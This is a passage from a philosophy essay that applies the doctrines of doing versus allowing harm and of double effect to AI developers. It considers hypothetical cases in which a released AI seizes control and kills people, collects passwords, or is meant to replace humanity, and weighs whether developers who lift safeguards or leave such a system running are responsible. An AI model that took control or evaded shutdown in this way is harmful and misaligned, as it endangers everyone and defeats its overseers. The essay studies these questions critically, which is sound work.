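The second test limits what the company may do to stop its AI. Suppose the managers wait so long that they can stop it only by cutting off a region's electricity, which would kill hospital patients on ventilators. Under the test, this seems impermissible. But the stranger on the mountain road was in no danger from the tea, whereas a takeover would probably kill the patients too. Many people who accept a constraint against killing also think it can be overridden when enough lives are at stake, and here billions are at stake rather than five. The test therefore restrains the company most when the danger is small or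 doubtful, because the patients would then probably have survived if the power had stayed on.

### Why it matters whose danger it is

Ingmar Persson doubts that anyone can justify both of these judgements. To explain the first, we have to give special weight to harm that comes from our own agency. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Persson finds "repulsive moral self-indulgence" in caring more about one's own violations of rights than about everyone else's. To explain the second, we have to give special weight to what a person does now, and he finds it mysterious that the present should matter so much. The encyclopedia's *Notes to Doing vs. Allowing Harm* reports a further worry from Hanna, that whatever explains one judgement tends to undermine the other. For example, if it matters so much that the poison is mine, it is unclear why I may not run someone over to keep it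 from killing five people.

Unruh answers that the poisoner is connected to the death in two ways. She put the poison in the pot, which is a way of doing harm, and she keeps quiet, which is a way of allowing it. But she wronged the man by endangering him, and people have special obligations to those they have wronged. Her obligation to him comes before helping strangers, but it doesn't permit her to kill a bystander to save him. Similarly, a thief must repay his victim before he gives to charity, but he may not rob someone else to get the money.

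This seems a good reply to the charge of self-indulgence, because the poisoner is acting on a duty to a particular man, not out of concern for her own moral purity. It also shows what is wrong with the managers' defence. They may be right that leaving the AI on was only an omission, but the company is also connected to the deaths by having trained and released the AI. It can't choose to be judged only for the omission, which is easier to justify.

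The reply works less well when a danger threatens everybody. The man with the teapot and the drowning strangers are different people, so it makes sense to ask whom the poisoner should help first. But two dangerous AIs might threaten the same people. If a company could stop either its own AI or a rival's much more dangerous one, the people to whom it owes special help would want it to stop the rival's. A company seldom faces this choice, because it usually has an off switch only for its own system.

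A company might also object that it wronged nobody, since it took every reasonable precaution before release. Unruh considers a poisoner who was not at fault because one of the victims had mislabelled a jar of arsenic. Once she learns what the jar held, it still seems she should save the people with the teapot before strangers. So even developers who released their AI blamelessly have a special duty to stop it once they learn it is dangerous.

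Warning signs are rarely conclusive, however. In another of Unruh's cases, the woman isn't sure whether she put arsenic or sugar in the tea. She can hurry back to pour it away, or she can save five strangers who have certainly swallowed arsenic. Unruh thinks it is permissible for her to go back, even if she is only 75 per cent certain that it was arsenic. A company's evidence might be much weaker. But the managers would give up only some income and convenience, whereas the woman gives up saving five people, so the managers need much less evidence before they must act.

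Persson and Savulescu (2005), in *McMahan on the Withdrawal of Life-Prolonging Aid*, deny that letting oneself kill is always harder to justify than letting someone die. They imagine doctors who start a machine that gives a dying patient a drug to prolong his life, but he turns out to be allergic to the drug. If they leave the machine on, the drug will kill him, and if they remove it, his disease will kill him at the same moment. Persson and Savulescu argue that if leaving it on would be slightly better for him and he wants that, the doctors should do so, even though they will then have killed him. This seems correct, but the patient is the one who dies either way, and he has agreed to the doctors' choice, whereas people endangered by an AI usually haven't agreed to anything.

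### Is leaving it on doing nothing?

If customers have downloaded the model and run it on their own machines, the company may only be able to warn them, as the poisoner can warn the man. But if the model runs on the company's servers, its staff pay for the electricity, replace broken parts and sign up new customers. Foot counts sustaining a harmful sequence as doing harm, so this company is more like a poisoner who keeps refilling the pot than one who only fails to warn the man.

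The staff who released the AI may have left by the time the warning signs appear. Unruh argues that companies and governments can still let themselves do harm, provided we can identify them as the same agent over time. In her example, a city council that once bought cheap, faulty switching equipment for its railway now fails to replace it, and so lets itself do harm. An interest group that could have pressured the council, but had no part in the purchase, merely allows the harm. A new chief executive is in the council's position when acting for the company, even if he personally had nothing to do with the release. A regulator who could have ordered a shutdown is more like the interest group.

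### Giving up the chance to stop

Hanna describes a more complicated case, in which a woman has started a threat that will kill five people. She presses a button that will save them but kill one other person. She can now press a second button, which would undo the first, so that the one would live and the five would die. Hanna thinks she must press it, because she should never have pressed the first. Unruh replies that the five are now safe, and that the second button would endanger them again. Unruh thinks the doctrine of doing and allowing doesn't settle the matter, because the woman lets herself do harm whichever option she chooses. A company could face a similar choice if it released a second AI to contain its first and then found that the second would kill other people.

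Unruh adds a third button, which the woman can press in advance to disable the second, so that she can't change her mind later. Unruh finds it unclear whether she may press it, because it is unclear whether she should later use the second. A company does something like pressing the third button when it publishes a model for anyone to copy, since it can never recall every copy. The company's case is usually easier to judge. Switching off a dangerous AI doesn't normally put a different group of people in mortal danger, so the company has little reason to give up the power to do it.

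People can also have duties to prevent themselves from doing harm later. Unruh's example is a woman prone to drunk driving, who ought to book a taxi before she goes out, even if donating the fare to charity would save a life. Similarly, developers should pay for a reliable means of stopping their AI before they release it. If they don't, they may later be unable to stop it, but this would no more excuse them than being too drunk to steer excuses a drunk driver.

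### The firefighter's net

The managers might also lift a safeguard because it slows the AI down and customers complain. This is an action, but it removes something that stood in the way of harm. McMahan's paired examples show how hard such cases are to classify.

A man jumps from a burning building. A firefighter has put a net under him, but the man's enemy takes it away and he dies. In a second version, the firefighter moves the net to another building, where it will save two people. McMahan thinks that the enemy does harm, while the firefighter merely allows it. He draws the same distinction between an enemy who sneaks into a hospital and turns off a patient's respirator and a doctor who turns it off with official approval.

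The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes four positions on cases like these. Quinn and Bennett count every removal of a barrier as doing harm, because the victim dies as a result of something the agent did. Samuel Rickless counts them all as allowing harm, and thinks that the enemy's malice distorts our judgement. McMahan and Woollard count some as doing harm and others as allowing it. Matthew Hanser, Timothy Hall, and Christian Barry and Gerhard Øverland put them in a third category.

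Woollard tests Rickless's suspicion about malice in *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I* with a case in which a man needs a net to save his wife, Violet, from another burning building. As with the car in the boulder's path, it matters who owns the net. He may take back his own net but not the jumper's. Malice can't explain the difference, because he wants to save Violet in both versions.

But Woollard admits that withdrawing a net is different from never offering it, even if you own the net. If the owner pulled it away only to protect its expensive frame from the heat, many people would call it murder. She explains this by saying that, even among ways of allowing harm, it also matters morally whether someone dies because of an action or an inaction. A company that removes its own safeguard to please customers is uncomfortably similar to that owner.

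Rickless makes an exception that could apply to the company, though his position may seem the most favourable to it. An innocent man stands on a gallows with a noose round his neck, and someone pulls the lever that opens the trapdoor. Pulling the lever removes the man's support, but Rickless says it also starts a harmful sequence, because none was under way before. If a safeguard is keeping a dangerous AI harmless, lifting it is like opening the trapdoor. Doing so would count as allowing harm only if the AI was already on its way to killing people and the safeguard would have stopped it.

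### McMahan's test

On McMahan's test, someone who removes a barrier merely allows harm if they provided it and it either needs more from them or has not yet begun to work. Otherwise, they do harm. The firefighter brought the net, and it had not yet caught anyone, so removing it merely allowed harm. The respirator was already working, but removing it also merely allowed harm, because the hospital had to keep supplying it and the doctor acted on the hospital's behalf.

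If a regulator or a customer installed the safeguard, the company fails the first condition and does harm by removing it, like the jumper's enemy. If the company installed it, the result depends on how it works. If the safeguard relies on staff reviewing the AI's activity every day, withdrawing it counts as allowing harm. A restriction that the company built in once and that needs no further effort seems to sustain itself, so removing it would count as doing harm, but only if it was already working.

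It is hard to say when lifting a restriction on an AI counts as killing rather than allowing deaths. If the AI has never tried anything dangerous, the restriction may be like a net that hasn't yet caught anybody, and lifting it would count as allowing. Strangely, the company would then have an easier defence if it lifted the restriction before the AI first tested it than if it did so afterwards.

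McMahan also says that protection isn't self-sustaining if it keeps using resources that properly belong to the provider, even when the provider needn't do anything more. Companies usually want to lift a safeguard because it uses their computing power or loses them business. So the test could classify lifting almost any such safeguard as allowing harm.

Persson and Savulescu think McMahan has let his moral views influence the classification. If resources properly belong to someone, he is entitled to withdraw them, so McMahan seems to call the withdrawal letting die because he already thinks it permissible. They think withdrawing life support always causes death, whoever owns it, although it is usually the disease that kills. They point out that on McMahan's view, someone who empties his aquarium lets his own fish die but kills one that has slipped in from the sea.

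### When the company also made the threat

According to McMahan's 1993 article, withdrawing aid is letting die if, among other things, the agent "is not causally responsible for the person's need for aid or protection". The firefighter didn't start the fire, but people need protection from the AI because the company made it, so this version of the test doesn't support the company's defence.

In his later book *The Ethics of Killing*, McMahan no longer treats this condition as necessary. As Persson and Savulescu explain, he considers someone who infects a man with a deadly disease, keeps the man alive by connecting their bodies, and then disconnects himself. On McMahan's view, disconnecting lets the man die, but it also makes the earlier infection a killing. By this reasoning, as with the poisoned teapot, a company that lifts its safeguard allows harm at that moment and makes its earlier release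 of the AI a killing, unless the AI's own decision changes that.

So the removal, considered by itself, can still count as allowing death, but this is a much weaker defense for the company than for the firefighter. If the person who brought the net had also set the building on fire, then by Hanna's first test he should leave the net under the person jumping to escape, even if two strangers need it at a building he didn't set alight. He certainly can't take it away just because he is tired of lending it.

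### Enabling as a third category

Barry and Øverland think the dispute over whether these cases are doings or allowings shows that we need a third category, enabling. Woollard (2019), in *Barry and Øverland on doing, allowing, and enabling harm*, explains that on their view an agent does harm when some action of hers is relevant to the harm and a complete causal process links the two. She allows harm when neither condition holds, and enables it when her action is relevant but the causal process is incomplete.

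If a cart is rolling towards Bill and Sue removes a rock that would have stopped it, she enables harm. If the rock is instead holding the cart still at the top of a hill, she does harm by removing the rock, because this releases the energy stored in the cart. A company that lifts a safeguard may therefore do harm if the AI was inactive, and merely enable harm if the AI was already attacking.

The comparison is imperfect, because an AI acts largely through messages, payments and commands. Woollard objects that a bank transfer or a new law can be part of an unbroken sequence without straightforwardly transferring or releasing energy. Barry and Øverland don't try to cover such cases. Woollard also objects that it matters who has a claim to the barrier. If a company has promised the public that it will keep a safeguard, the public may have a claim to it even though the company owns it.

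On Barry and Øverland's view, people who enable harm must accept greater costs to protect the victims than people who merely allow it, but smaller costs than people who do it. Doers and enablers both "give rise to cost", which means that somebody suffers because of their presence. In *Harm, responsibility, and enforceability*, his reply to critics, Barry (2019) says that the victims can tell them, "I would be doing just fine if you were not around". The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of *Responding to Global Poverty* questions whether cost can explain the three categories, since who gives rise to it already depends on how each person was causally involved. Still, the victims' complaint is powerful, and people threatened by an AI could make it to the company that built it, however we classify the lifting of the safeguard.

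Barry thinks that knowingly giving others the means to do harm is an especially bad form of enabling, as when a rich country sells arms to a dictatorship that terrorises its people. Managers who saw the warning signs and then gave their AI control of more machinery would be doing something similar, though they would be less certain of the result.

The developers might also keep the warning signs secret. In *Doing, Allowing, and Enabling Harm*, Barry, Lindauer and Øverland describe a man, Tom, who could get out of the way of a rolling cart until John puts down a rock that blocks his escape. They count this as enabling too. A company that says nothing is like the poisoner who keeps quiet. But if it assures regulators and customers that its AI is safe, it is more like John, because they might otherwise have shut the system down or disconnected it. Hanser calls this preventing people from being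 saved, and thinks it is no worse in itself than allowing harm. But he makes an exception when what the victims need doesn't belong to the person preventing the rescue, and neither the regulators' powers nor the customers' machines belong to the company.

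## Does it matter that the deaths were foreseen but not intended?

The managers who lift a safeguard to please customers don't want anyone to die, and neither do the developers who released the AI. According to the doctrine of double effect, this can affect whether they act permissibly, because a proportionate reason sometimes justifies causing a harm as a foreseen side effect even though it would be wrong to intend the same harm as an end or a means.

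### Self-defence and the four conditions

Philosophers usually trace the doctrine of double effect to Thomas Aquinas, who asked in the thirteenth century whether someone may kill an attacker in self-defence. Augustine had thought not, because he believed people who kill to save themselves love themselves too much. Aquinas replied that an act can have two effects, "only one of which is intended". The defender intends to save his own life, and the attacker's death is an unintended second effect. But Aquinas added that a defender who uses more force than he needs acts wrongly, even if he only means to protect himself.

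Later Catholic writers applied the idea to innocent victims as well as attackers. The best-known version is from the Jesuit theologian Joseph Mangan in 1949. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Mangan held that a person may perform an act that has both a good and a bad effect only if it meets four conditions. The act itself must be good or at least morally neutral. The person must intend the good effect and not the bad one. The bad effect must not be the means of producing the good one. There must also be "a proportionately grave reason" for permitting the bad effect.

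In the Catholic tradition, no benefit can justify intentionally killing an innocent person. Secular philosophers who accept the doctrine often hold a weaker view, that an intended harm needs a stronger justification than the same harm caused as a side effect.

### The seizure case

Training a model and releasing it don't seem wrong in themselves. Describing the act as "releasing a deadly AI" includes its bad effect, which the other conditions are meant to deal with, so that description isn't a reason to think the act is wrong in itself. A company that lied to regulators to get its model approved would fail Mangan's first condition, because the lie would be wrong even if the model turned out to be harmless.

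The developers also intend only good or harmless effects, such as new medicines, satisfied customers and a profit. To check whether the deaths are a means to any of these, we can ask whether their plan would still succeed if the AI harmed nobody. The pilot who aims at civilians fails if they have all left town, whereas the pilot who aims at the factory would be relieved to find the houses around it empty. The developers are like the second pilot, because their plan would have gone much better if the AI had never attacked anyone.

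The seizure case therefore easily meets the first three conditions, as do most disasters that people cause by accident, but that doesn't make the release permissible. A doctor who treats kidney stone pain with a lethal dose of morphine may intend only to relieve the pain, yet nobody would think the dose justified.

Foot also used her example of the deadly fumes to argue against the doctrine. The poisoning is only a side effect, so the case meets Mangan's first three conditions, and saving several people at the cost of one might seem proportionate. Yet Foot thinks it would be wrong to go ahead, because the manufacturer would be doing harm. If she is right, developers who show that they didn't intend the deaths have answered only one of the objections to what they did.

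### The price of a side effect

The verdict depends mostly on the fourth condition, which is also the vaguest. Peter Cataldo, a writer on Catholic health care, reports that the tradition considers several things besides the size of the harm, including how certain it is and how strongly the agent is obliged to prevent it. In the seizure case, the harm could hardly be worse and the obligation to prevent it is very strong, but the harm is far from certain. Critics such as Alison McIntyre and Nancy Davis argue that once we spell out what counts as a good enough reason, that explanation is all the justification we need and the doctrine adds nothing. Whether any benefit of AI could be a good enough reason is a separate question.

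Even a proportionate reason isn't enough if there is a less harmful way to get the same benefit. In the *New Catholic Encyclopedia*'s version of the conditions, someone who can achieve the good effect without the bad one should do so. If a company could find the same medicines with a narrower AI that couldn't take control, the medicines wouldn't justify releasing a more dangerous one.

Michael Walzer made a stronger demand in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977). He thought that soldiers must not only avoid aiming at civilians but also try to reduce the harm to them, even at risk to themselves. One of his examples is the Free French pilots who bombed military targets in German-occupied France. They flew low so that their bombs would hit fewer French civilians, although this made the pilots more likely to be shot down.

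Developers could meet Walzer's demand by delaying a release, paying for outside tests or selling a weaker model, even if they lost customers. They don't meet it just because they and their own families would die in a takeover too, since sharing a danger is different from accepting a loss to reduce it. In the same way, a pilot who is careless about where his bombs fall is still careless if his own house is in the town.

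The comparison with pilots is also limited because pilots know how to make their bombing more accurate, whereas developers may not know how to make an AI safe, whatever they are willing to sacrifice. If so, the only sacrifice that would protect people is not releasing the AI. The laws of war also require armies, where possible, to warn civilians and move them away from military targets. Developers can warn people about an AI that might take over the whole world, but no one can move out of its reach.

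### Four people

Combining the doctrine with the distinction between doing and allowing harm gives four possible positions:

| | Intends the harm | Foresees the harm but does not intend it |
|---|---|---|
| **Does harm** | A developer in the replacement case whose plan requires getting rid of people | A developer in the seizure case |
| **Allows harm** | An official who lets an AI accident happen so that it will serve as a warning | A government that fails to regulate AI because it wants economic growth |

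The top row assumes that the developers still count as doing harm even though the AI makes its own decision. "Foresees" is a little strong for the right-hand column, because the developer and the government may foresee only a risk.

If both distinctions matter, the replacement developer's conduct is the hardest to justify and the government's is the easiest. The doctrines provide no way to compare the other two, so it is unclear whether an official who deliberately lets a hundred people die does something harder to justify than a company that accidentally kills the same number with a product it knew was dangerous.

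### Letting an accident happen as a warning

The official in the table comes from a debate among philosophers. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne think an accident is one of the more plausible ways humanity might come to ban the development of extremely powerful AI. They note that the *Hindenburg* disaster ended the development of airships. But accidents don't always lead to bans, since cars kill over a million people a year and keep getting bigger.

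They imagine that in 2030 a safety technology stops an AI from destroying a small city. Since nothing terrible happens, nobody intervenes, and ten years later a stronger AI gets past the same technology and destroys humanity. Preventing an accident can therefore remove a warning that might have led people to intervene. They recommend also working on "accident leveraging", which means making any accident that does occur more likely to lead to a ban.

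Vredenburgh, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, applies double effect to this idea. She describes a regulator who believes that only an accident will create enough support for a ban, and who therefore interprets the safety rules as requiring very little. He intends people to be harmed because it will help others, so he seems to use the victims as a mere means. If he had enforced the rules just as loosely to promote growth, he would not have used anyone in this way, although the same people might have died. The test for a means also suggests this difference, because his plan to bring about a ban fails if no accident occurs, whereas a plan to promote growth would still succeed completely.

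Vredenburgh's uncomfortable conclusion is that if regulators may not aim at accidents, humanity's survival may depend on whether it happens to have an accident bad enough to prompt a ban but not bad enough to destroy us.

Sterri and Peder Skjelbred also criticise the proposal in *Automation and Its Discontents*. They doubt that it can be permissible to make serious accidents much more likely for the sake of a ban that may never come and may not be needed. They also think the strategy might fail. A dangerous AI might behave well, and so give no warning, until it was too powerful to stop. And people who did nothing to prevent an accident would find it hard to cite it convincingly in a campaign for a ban.

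Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne reply that they never proposed causing accidents, only making good use of those that happen. They also deny that they would be allowing accidents in the morally relevant sense. They think someone allows an accident in this sense mainly when he knows he could have prevented it and people ordinarily expect him to help. Otherwise everyone would always be allowing accidents, since no one does everything possible to prevent them.

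This is a good defence of someone who only prepares for an accident. Surgeons who transplant the organs of people killed on the roads don't intend the crashes, and they would be glad if there were fewer. But the defence doesn't excuse a regulator, whose job is to prevent accidents. The original proposal also goes beyond preparation when it suggests that people who take accident leveraging seriously may have reason to prefer making companies pay after an accident to making them get a licence beforehand, and adds that paying afterwards is less likely to prevent accidents. The comparison with surgeons fails for someone who supports a rule because it will prevent fewer accidents.

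Sterri and Skjelbred's alternative is to rely on anger about unemployment. They suggest that people who want a ban might support faster automation in the short run, because workers "need to feel the pain" before they will demand one. They admit this is ethically dubious, but think it is better than leveraging accidents, partly because we generally accept that firms may replace workers with machines.

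We accept the harm to workers when a firm replaces them to save money. The firm's plan would succeed just as well if they all found better jobs the next day. By contrast, someone who speeds up automation so that workers will suffer and protest needs them to suffer. This harm is less serious than that of a deadly accident, but it is a means to an end in the same way.

### Welcoming a successor

The intention to cause harm is clearest in the replacement case. But someone can welcome AI successors without intending to bring them about.

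Richard Sutton, a computer scientist who won the Turing Award, told the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel that he thinks "succession to digital intelligence or augmented humans is inevitable". He believes we should be proud of this transition. In his February 2026 talk *The future of AI*, he described AI as the next big step in the development of the universe, to be welcomed with "courage, pride, and a sense of adventure".

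Sutton also told Patel that any change should be "voluntary rather than imposed on people", which rules out a takeover. He has been less reassuring about extinction. According to Landymore, in *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind*, he told the *Wall Street Journal* that if humans were really holding the universe back from being the best it could be, "I think it would be OK". The headline overstates the quotation. Accepting an outcome under some condition is different from hoping for it, and even more different from planning it. Landymore also notes that Sutton isn't in charge at a big technology company or designing its models.

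Dan Faggella, who organised the "Worthy Successor" symposium, has a more definite aim. In a report republished by the Center for Genetics and Society, he says that advanced AI should be so powerful and wise that we would "prefer that it (not humanity) determine the future path of life itself". He wants humans to give up control of the future, but this does not mean he wants them dead.

AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026), an essay hostile to both utilitarians and people like Sutton, describes another possible attitude. Some utilitarians may want the universe to contain enormous numbers of happy AIs and accept some risk of human extinction to get it, though they might prefer humans to survive as well. They don't intend the extinction, so in the table they belong with the developers in the seizure case.

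The essay also reports an estimate by the AI researcher Andrew Critch that about 10 per cent of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because they think AI will be morally superior. This is one person's estimate, and it doesn't measure how many of them are trying to cause extinction.

Double effect distinguishes a welcome side effect from an intended effect. Suppose a doctor gives a dying patient a painkiller and thinks it would be a mercy if the drug also shortened his life. If she gives it only for the pain, and would give the same dose even if it didn't shorten his life, she doesn't intend to shorten it. Similarly, developers who build an AI for money may be quietly pleased at the thought that it might replace us, without intending it to.

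But such developers will find it hard to meet Walzer's demand, because they have little reason to pay for protection against something they would welcome. Sutton told the *Wall Street Journal* that much of the discussion about AI assumes we want to control it, and asked whether parents would want a button to turn off a child who did the wrong thing. Someone who thinks of an off switch this way is unlikely to give up much profit to make sure it works.

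### Can someone intend the inheritance but not the loss?

A developer in the replacement case might say in his defense that he intends only for AIs to inherit the world, and that humans losing it is a foreseen side effect.

He might have a point, since someone can want to live in his uncle's house without wanting his uncle to die, and can hope to succeed his manager without wishing her any harm. But many people who plainly intend harm could offer the same sort of excuse. Bennett pointed out that even the bomber who attacks civilians doesn't strictly need them dead. The bomber only needs the enemy to believe they are dead until the war is over, and his plan would work just as well if they then came back to life. In an example of Foot's, a fat man stuck in the mouth of a cave traps a party of explorers inside, and they blow him up with dynamite to get out. It would be ridiculous for them to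 say that they intended only to blow him to pieces, and that his death was a side effect.

Philosophers call this the problem of closeness. Some harms are so close to what a person intends that it seems absurd to call them side effects, but it is hard to say what makes them close enough. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, no clear solution has emerged. Without one, almost anyone could avoid the doctrine's prohibition on intended harm by describing their plan so that the harm counts as a side effect.

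Quinn tried to avoid the problem by revising the doctrine so that the agent need not intend the harm itself. It is enough that he deliberately involves people in something because involving them serves his purpose, and that they are harmed as a result. Quinn calls this direct agency. The bomber deliberately involves civilians in an explosion to frighten their government, so his agency is direct whether or not he strictly needs them to die. The other pilot intends nothing for the people who live near the factory. Quinn thinks direct agency can sometimes be justified, but that it takes a greater benefit to justify it than indirect agency does.

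The replacement developer seems to be guilty of direct agency. He intends to take factories, land and governments out of human hands, because the AIs can't inherit the world otherwise. If people starve as a result, they die because of something he intended for them, and the fact that he didn't intend them to starve is no defence. The developers in the seizure case don't intend anything of this kind for their victims.

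Quinn also distinguishes between people who benefit from their victims' presence and people who want to remove their victims as an obstacle. He thinks harming people in the first way is harder to justify. The bomber uses the civilians, whereas the replacement developer would have preferred that no humans were in the way. On Quinn's view, this difference counts slightly in the developer's favour. That is hard to accept if the developer means to remove everyone, since people driven from land that someone else wanted would not feel much better on learning that they were an obstacle and were not being used.

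Another difficulty is that direct agency includes many acts that seem admirable. A soldier who throws himself on a grenade to save his comrades deliberately involves himself in the explosion. Shelly Kagan points out that if someone else pushed him onto the grenade for the same reason, we would certainly say that person intended the harm as a means. This makes it hard to maintain, as defenders of the doctrine traditionally do, that the soldier's death is a mere side effect when he jumps. Quinn can reply that direct agency is sometimes justified, and the soldier's consent seems to justify it here, but humanity hasn't consented to being replaced.

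William FitzPatrick thinks Quinn's change is a mistake and defends the older idea that intending harm is what matters. In a 2006 article on closeness, he distinguishes between what an intended event causes and what it amounts to. The death of the man in the cave consists in his being blown to pieces and isn't a further effect of it, so the explorers can't intend to blow him to pieces and merely foresee his death. Destroying a factory, by contrast, only causes the deaths of the people next door, who would have lived if they had been somewhere else.

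On this account, the developer's defence depends on what he means by inheriting the world. If he wants AIs to have the final say over the future, he intends humans not to have it, because these are two descriptions of the same state of affairs. Similarly, a general can't intend to win a war while merely foreseeing that the enemy will lose. Faggella makes this explicit with the phrase "(not humanity)". But if the developer only wants AIs to flourish alongside us, or to settle other planets, humans need not lose anything, and any loss could be a side effect.

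FitzPatrick's account and Quinn's give different results if AIs take control and people then starve. On FitzPatrick's account, the developer intends humanity's disempowerment but may merely foresee the deaths, because losing control doesn't consist in dying. On Quinn's, the deaths also fall under direct agency, because they result from the loss of control that the developer intended.

Quinn's result seems better in this case. If an army seized all the farms on an island to give them to settlers, knowing that the islanders would starve, few people would think those deaths comparable to the deaths near the bombed factory. We should be a little cautious about this judgement, since Joshua Knobe's experiments suggest that people are more likely to call a result intentional when they disapprove of it. But Quinn's view doesn't require us to call the deaths intentional.

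In the worst version of the replacement case, the developer expects people to fight back or switch the AIs off, and plans for the AIs to kill them first. The deaths are then a means to the developer's goal, and neither account is needed to show this.

At the other extreme, if everyone freely agreed to hand over control, as Sutton's remark about voluntary change might suggest, the handover wouldn't be an AI takeover. But it is hard to see how a company could get such an agreement. People who buy its products haven't agreed to be replaced, and those who refuse to use them certainly haven't.

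### Releasing an AI to learn from its failures

Suppose a company thinks laboratory tests can't reveal every problem with its model, so it releases the model partly to find out how it fails. It hopes to make later models safer by correcting small problems now. Is the company using the public as a means?

On the traditional version of the doctrine, the harm usually isn't a means, although the risk may be. If the model never harms anybody, the company still learns what it wanted to know, because it finds out that the model is safer than it feared. The company would be more like Vredenburgh's regulator if it needed some failures, for instance to train its next model on examples of accidents.

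Quinn's version is less favourable to the company. People who use the model are the subjects of an experiment, and the company deliberately gives it to them to see what will happen. If the model then persuades one of them to take a dangerous drug, he is harmed through his involvement in something that serves the company's purpose. Quinn's view counts this against the company even though the injury itself wasn't useful.

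Researchers who test a new drug also involve people in this way, and we generally accept it because the volunteers know the risks and agree to them. Customers might agree to some of the risks of an AI if the company described them honestly. But the AI can also harm people who have never used it or agreed to any of its risks, such as a pedestrian or a patient whose hospital loses its computers.

The objection applies mainly to ordinary accidents. The company couldn't use anything it learned from a takeover, and it doesn't need to endanger everyone to observe its customers. So even on Quinn's account, most of the people killed in the seizure case die as a side effect of the experiment. This is a weak defence, because a researcher who tests a drug on volunteers still acts wrongly if he accidentally releases a plague. But he acts wrongly because the risk to everyone else is disproportionate or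 violates their rights, not because he is using them.

The company might compare itself to a surgeon who performs a risky operation to save a patient's life. The surgeon intends to expose the patient to a risk, but that risk is smaller than the risk of not operating. If the company's AI lowered everyone's risk of death, its experiment would be much easier to defend. But the company would have to show that the AI lowers the risk for the people it endangers, and a surgeon has usually asked the patient first.

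### Does permissibility depend on intention at all?

Judith Jarvis Thomson rejected the doctrine of double effect because she thought that whether an act is permissible doesn't depend on the agent's intentions. In "Self-Defense" (1991), she imagines a pilot who has been ordered to bomb a munitions factory next to a children's hospital and asks whether he may do it. She thinks it would be absurd to answer that he may drop the bombs if he means to destroy the factory but not if he means to kill the children. He needs to know about the factory, the hospital and the war, and he can't learn about these by examining his own mind.

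T. M. Scanlon developed a similar objection in *Moral Dimensions* (2008). He thinks that intentions usually bear on how well a person decided what to do, not on whether the act was permissible. He can still condemn the bomber who aims at civilians. In his view, a military advantage such as destroying a weapons factory can sometimes justify endangering civilians, but frightening a population by killing some of it isn't the right kind of advantage. The two pilots' acts therefore differ in whether a military advantage could justify them, whatever the pilots intend.

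Suppose two companies are about to release identical AIs after identical tests. One hopes to sell office software, and the other secretly hopes that its AI will replace humanity. A regulator deciding which release to permit would want to know what each AI was likely to do, and the evidence about that is the same for both. The two releases therefore put the public in equal danger, and people have the same reason to object to each. The second company's directors have worse characters, but it seems odd to say that only their release is impermissible.

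One way to defend the doctrine is to say that it permits a harmful act only if there is an adequate justification for it that doesn't depend on the harm, whatever the agent's private thoughts. A pilot who hates children may still bomb the factory if destroying it is important enough, while the other bomber has no such target to justify his act. Likewise, if office software could justify the risk of releasing the AI, it could justify both companies' releases. This version avoids Thomson's objection only by giving up much of what people thought the doctrine said about intentions.

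A better defence begins from the fact that developing an AI, unlike dropping a bomb, takes years and requires a new decision whenever something unexpected happens. The developers' intentions guide these decisions. If the AI starts collecting passwords, the company that wants to sell office software has a reason to stop it, whereas the company that wants a successor has a reason to leave it alone. If the AI turns out to be harmless, the first company has succeeded, but the second has to try again. The two companies can behave identically for a while, but they are following different plans. We can judge the plans themselves, and it is impermissible to follow a plan to help an AI take over whenever possible.

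This also explains why the regulator would have a good reason to refuse the second company's release if she discovered its real aim, even though the test results were the same. She would no longer trust the company to act on warning signs.

Scanlon can accept most of this. He agrees that intentions help us predict what people will do, and he could say that the later acts, such as leaving the AI on, are impermissible, rather than the intention behind them. Defenders of the doctrine will answer that the second company already does something wrong when it starts training, even if it never gets the chance to ignore a warning. Quinn gives a reason for thinking so. In his view, people have a right not to be made to serve purposes they haven't agreed to. The bomber treats civilians as if they were his to use, and a company that sets out to give humanity's future to AI similarly treats that future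 as if it belonged to the company.

If Thomson and Scanlon are right, the developers in the seizure case cannot defend the release on the grounds that nobody wanted the deaths. Even if Thomson and Scanlon are wrong, the developers avoid only the special objection to intending harm, and they still need a reason grave enough to justify endangering everyone.

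## Does taking a chance of killing everyone count as killing?

Bob knows that the boulder will crush Victor if he pushes it, so a constraint against killing clearly applies to him. Developers who release an AI know only that it might take over, and they may expect that it won't. It is much less clear what the constraint forbids when an act could kill everyone but probably won't kill anyone.

### The risk and the result

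Imagine two planets that are exactly alike until the day a company on each releases an AI. Given the evidence both companies have, there is a one-in-ten chance that the AI will take control. On the first planet it does, and most people die. On the second, the AI turns out to be harmless and the company gets rich.

The two companies did the same thing if we judge the releases by the risk at the time, although only the first is responsible for any deaths if we judge by what happened. Killing requires a death, so the second company has killed nobody. But advice about whether to release an AI can't depend on a result that nobody knows yet.

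The philosopher Frank Jackson illustrates this with a doctor who has three drugs for a patient's skin complaint. One would relieve it. Of the other two, one would cure it completely and one would kill him, but she can't tell which is which. She should obviously prescribe the drug that relieves it, although she knows that one of the others would have a better result.

An act that kills someone is still a killing even if death was unlikely beforehand. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a poisoner who adds small amounts of poison to her victim's meals. There is a 20 per cent chance that the poison won't kill him, but if he dies of it, she has killed him. Conversely, if nobody else can water a plant, someone can guarantee its death merely by failing to water it. So we can't tell from the probability of a harm whether the agent does it or allows it.

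The poisoner's victim was likely to die, and Bennett doubts that "killing" is the right word when an act raises the risk of death only from zero to 10 per cent. But if a man fires a rifle over a distant town for fun and the bullet fatally hits someone, he has killed her, however unlikely that was. Favourable odds show at best that the developers on the first planet were entitled to take the chance, which doesn't mean that they didn't kill anyone.

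The second planet has a real precedent. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, recalls that Manhattan Project physicists wondered whether a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. Three of them investigated and found it very unlikely. Their report, dated 1946, still described further work on the subject as "highly desirable", but the project had already carried out its first test in July 1945. We now know that the atmosphere could not have caught fire.

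In one sense, then, the danger was never there. A company could say the same about an AI that turned out to be harmless, because the model's aims were already in place before the release and the 10 per cent measured only what the company didn't know. But someone who points a gun at a sleeping stranger and pulls the trigger without checking whether it is loaded can't excuse himself by saying that the chamber was empty. The stranger can complain that he gambled with her life, given what he knew. If so, the physicists needed a justification in July 1945, and later discoveries in physics could not provide one.

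### What developers say the risk is

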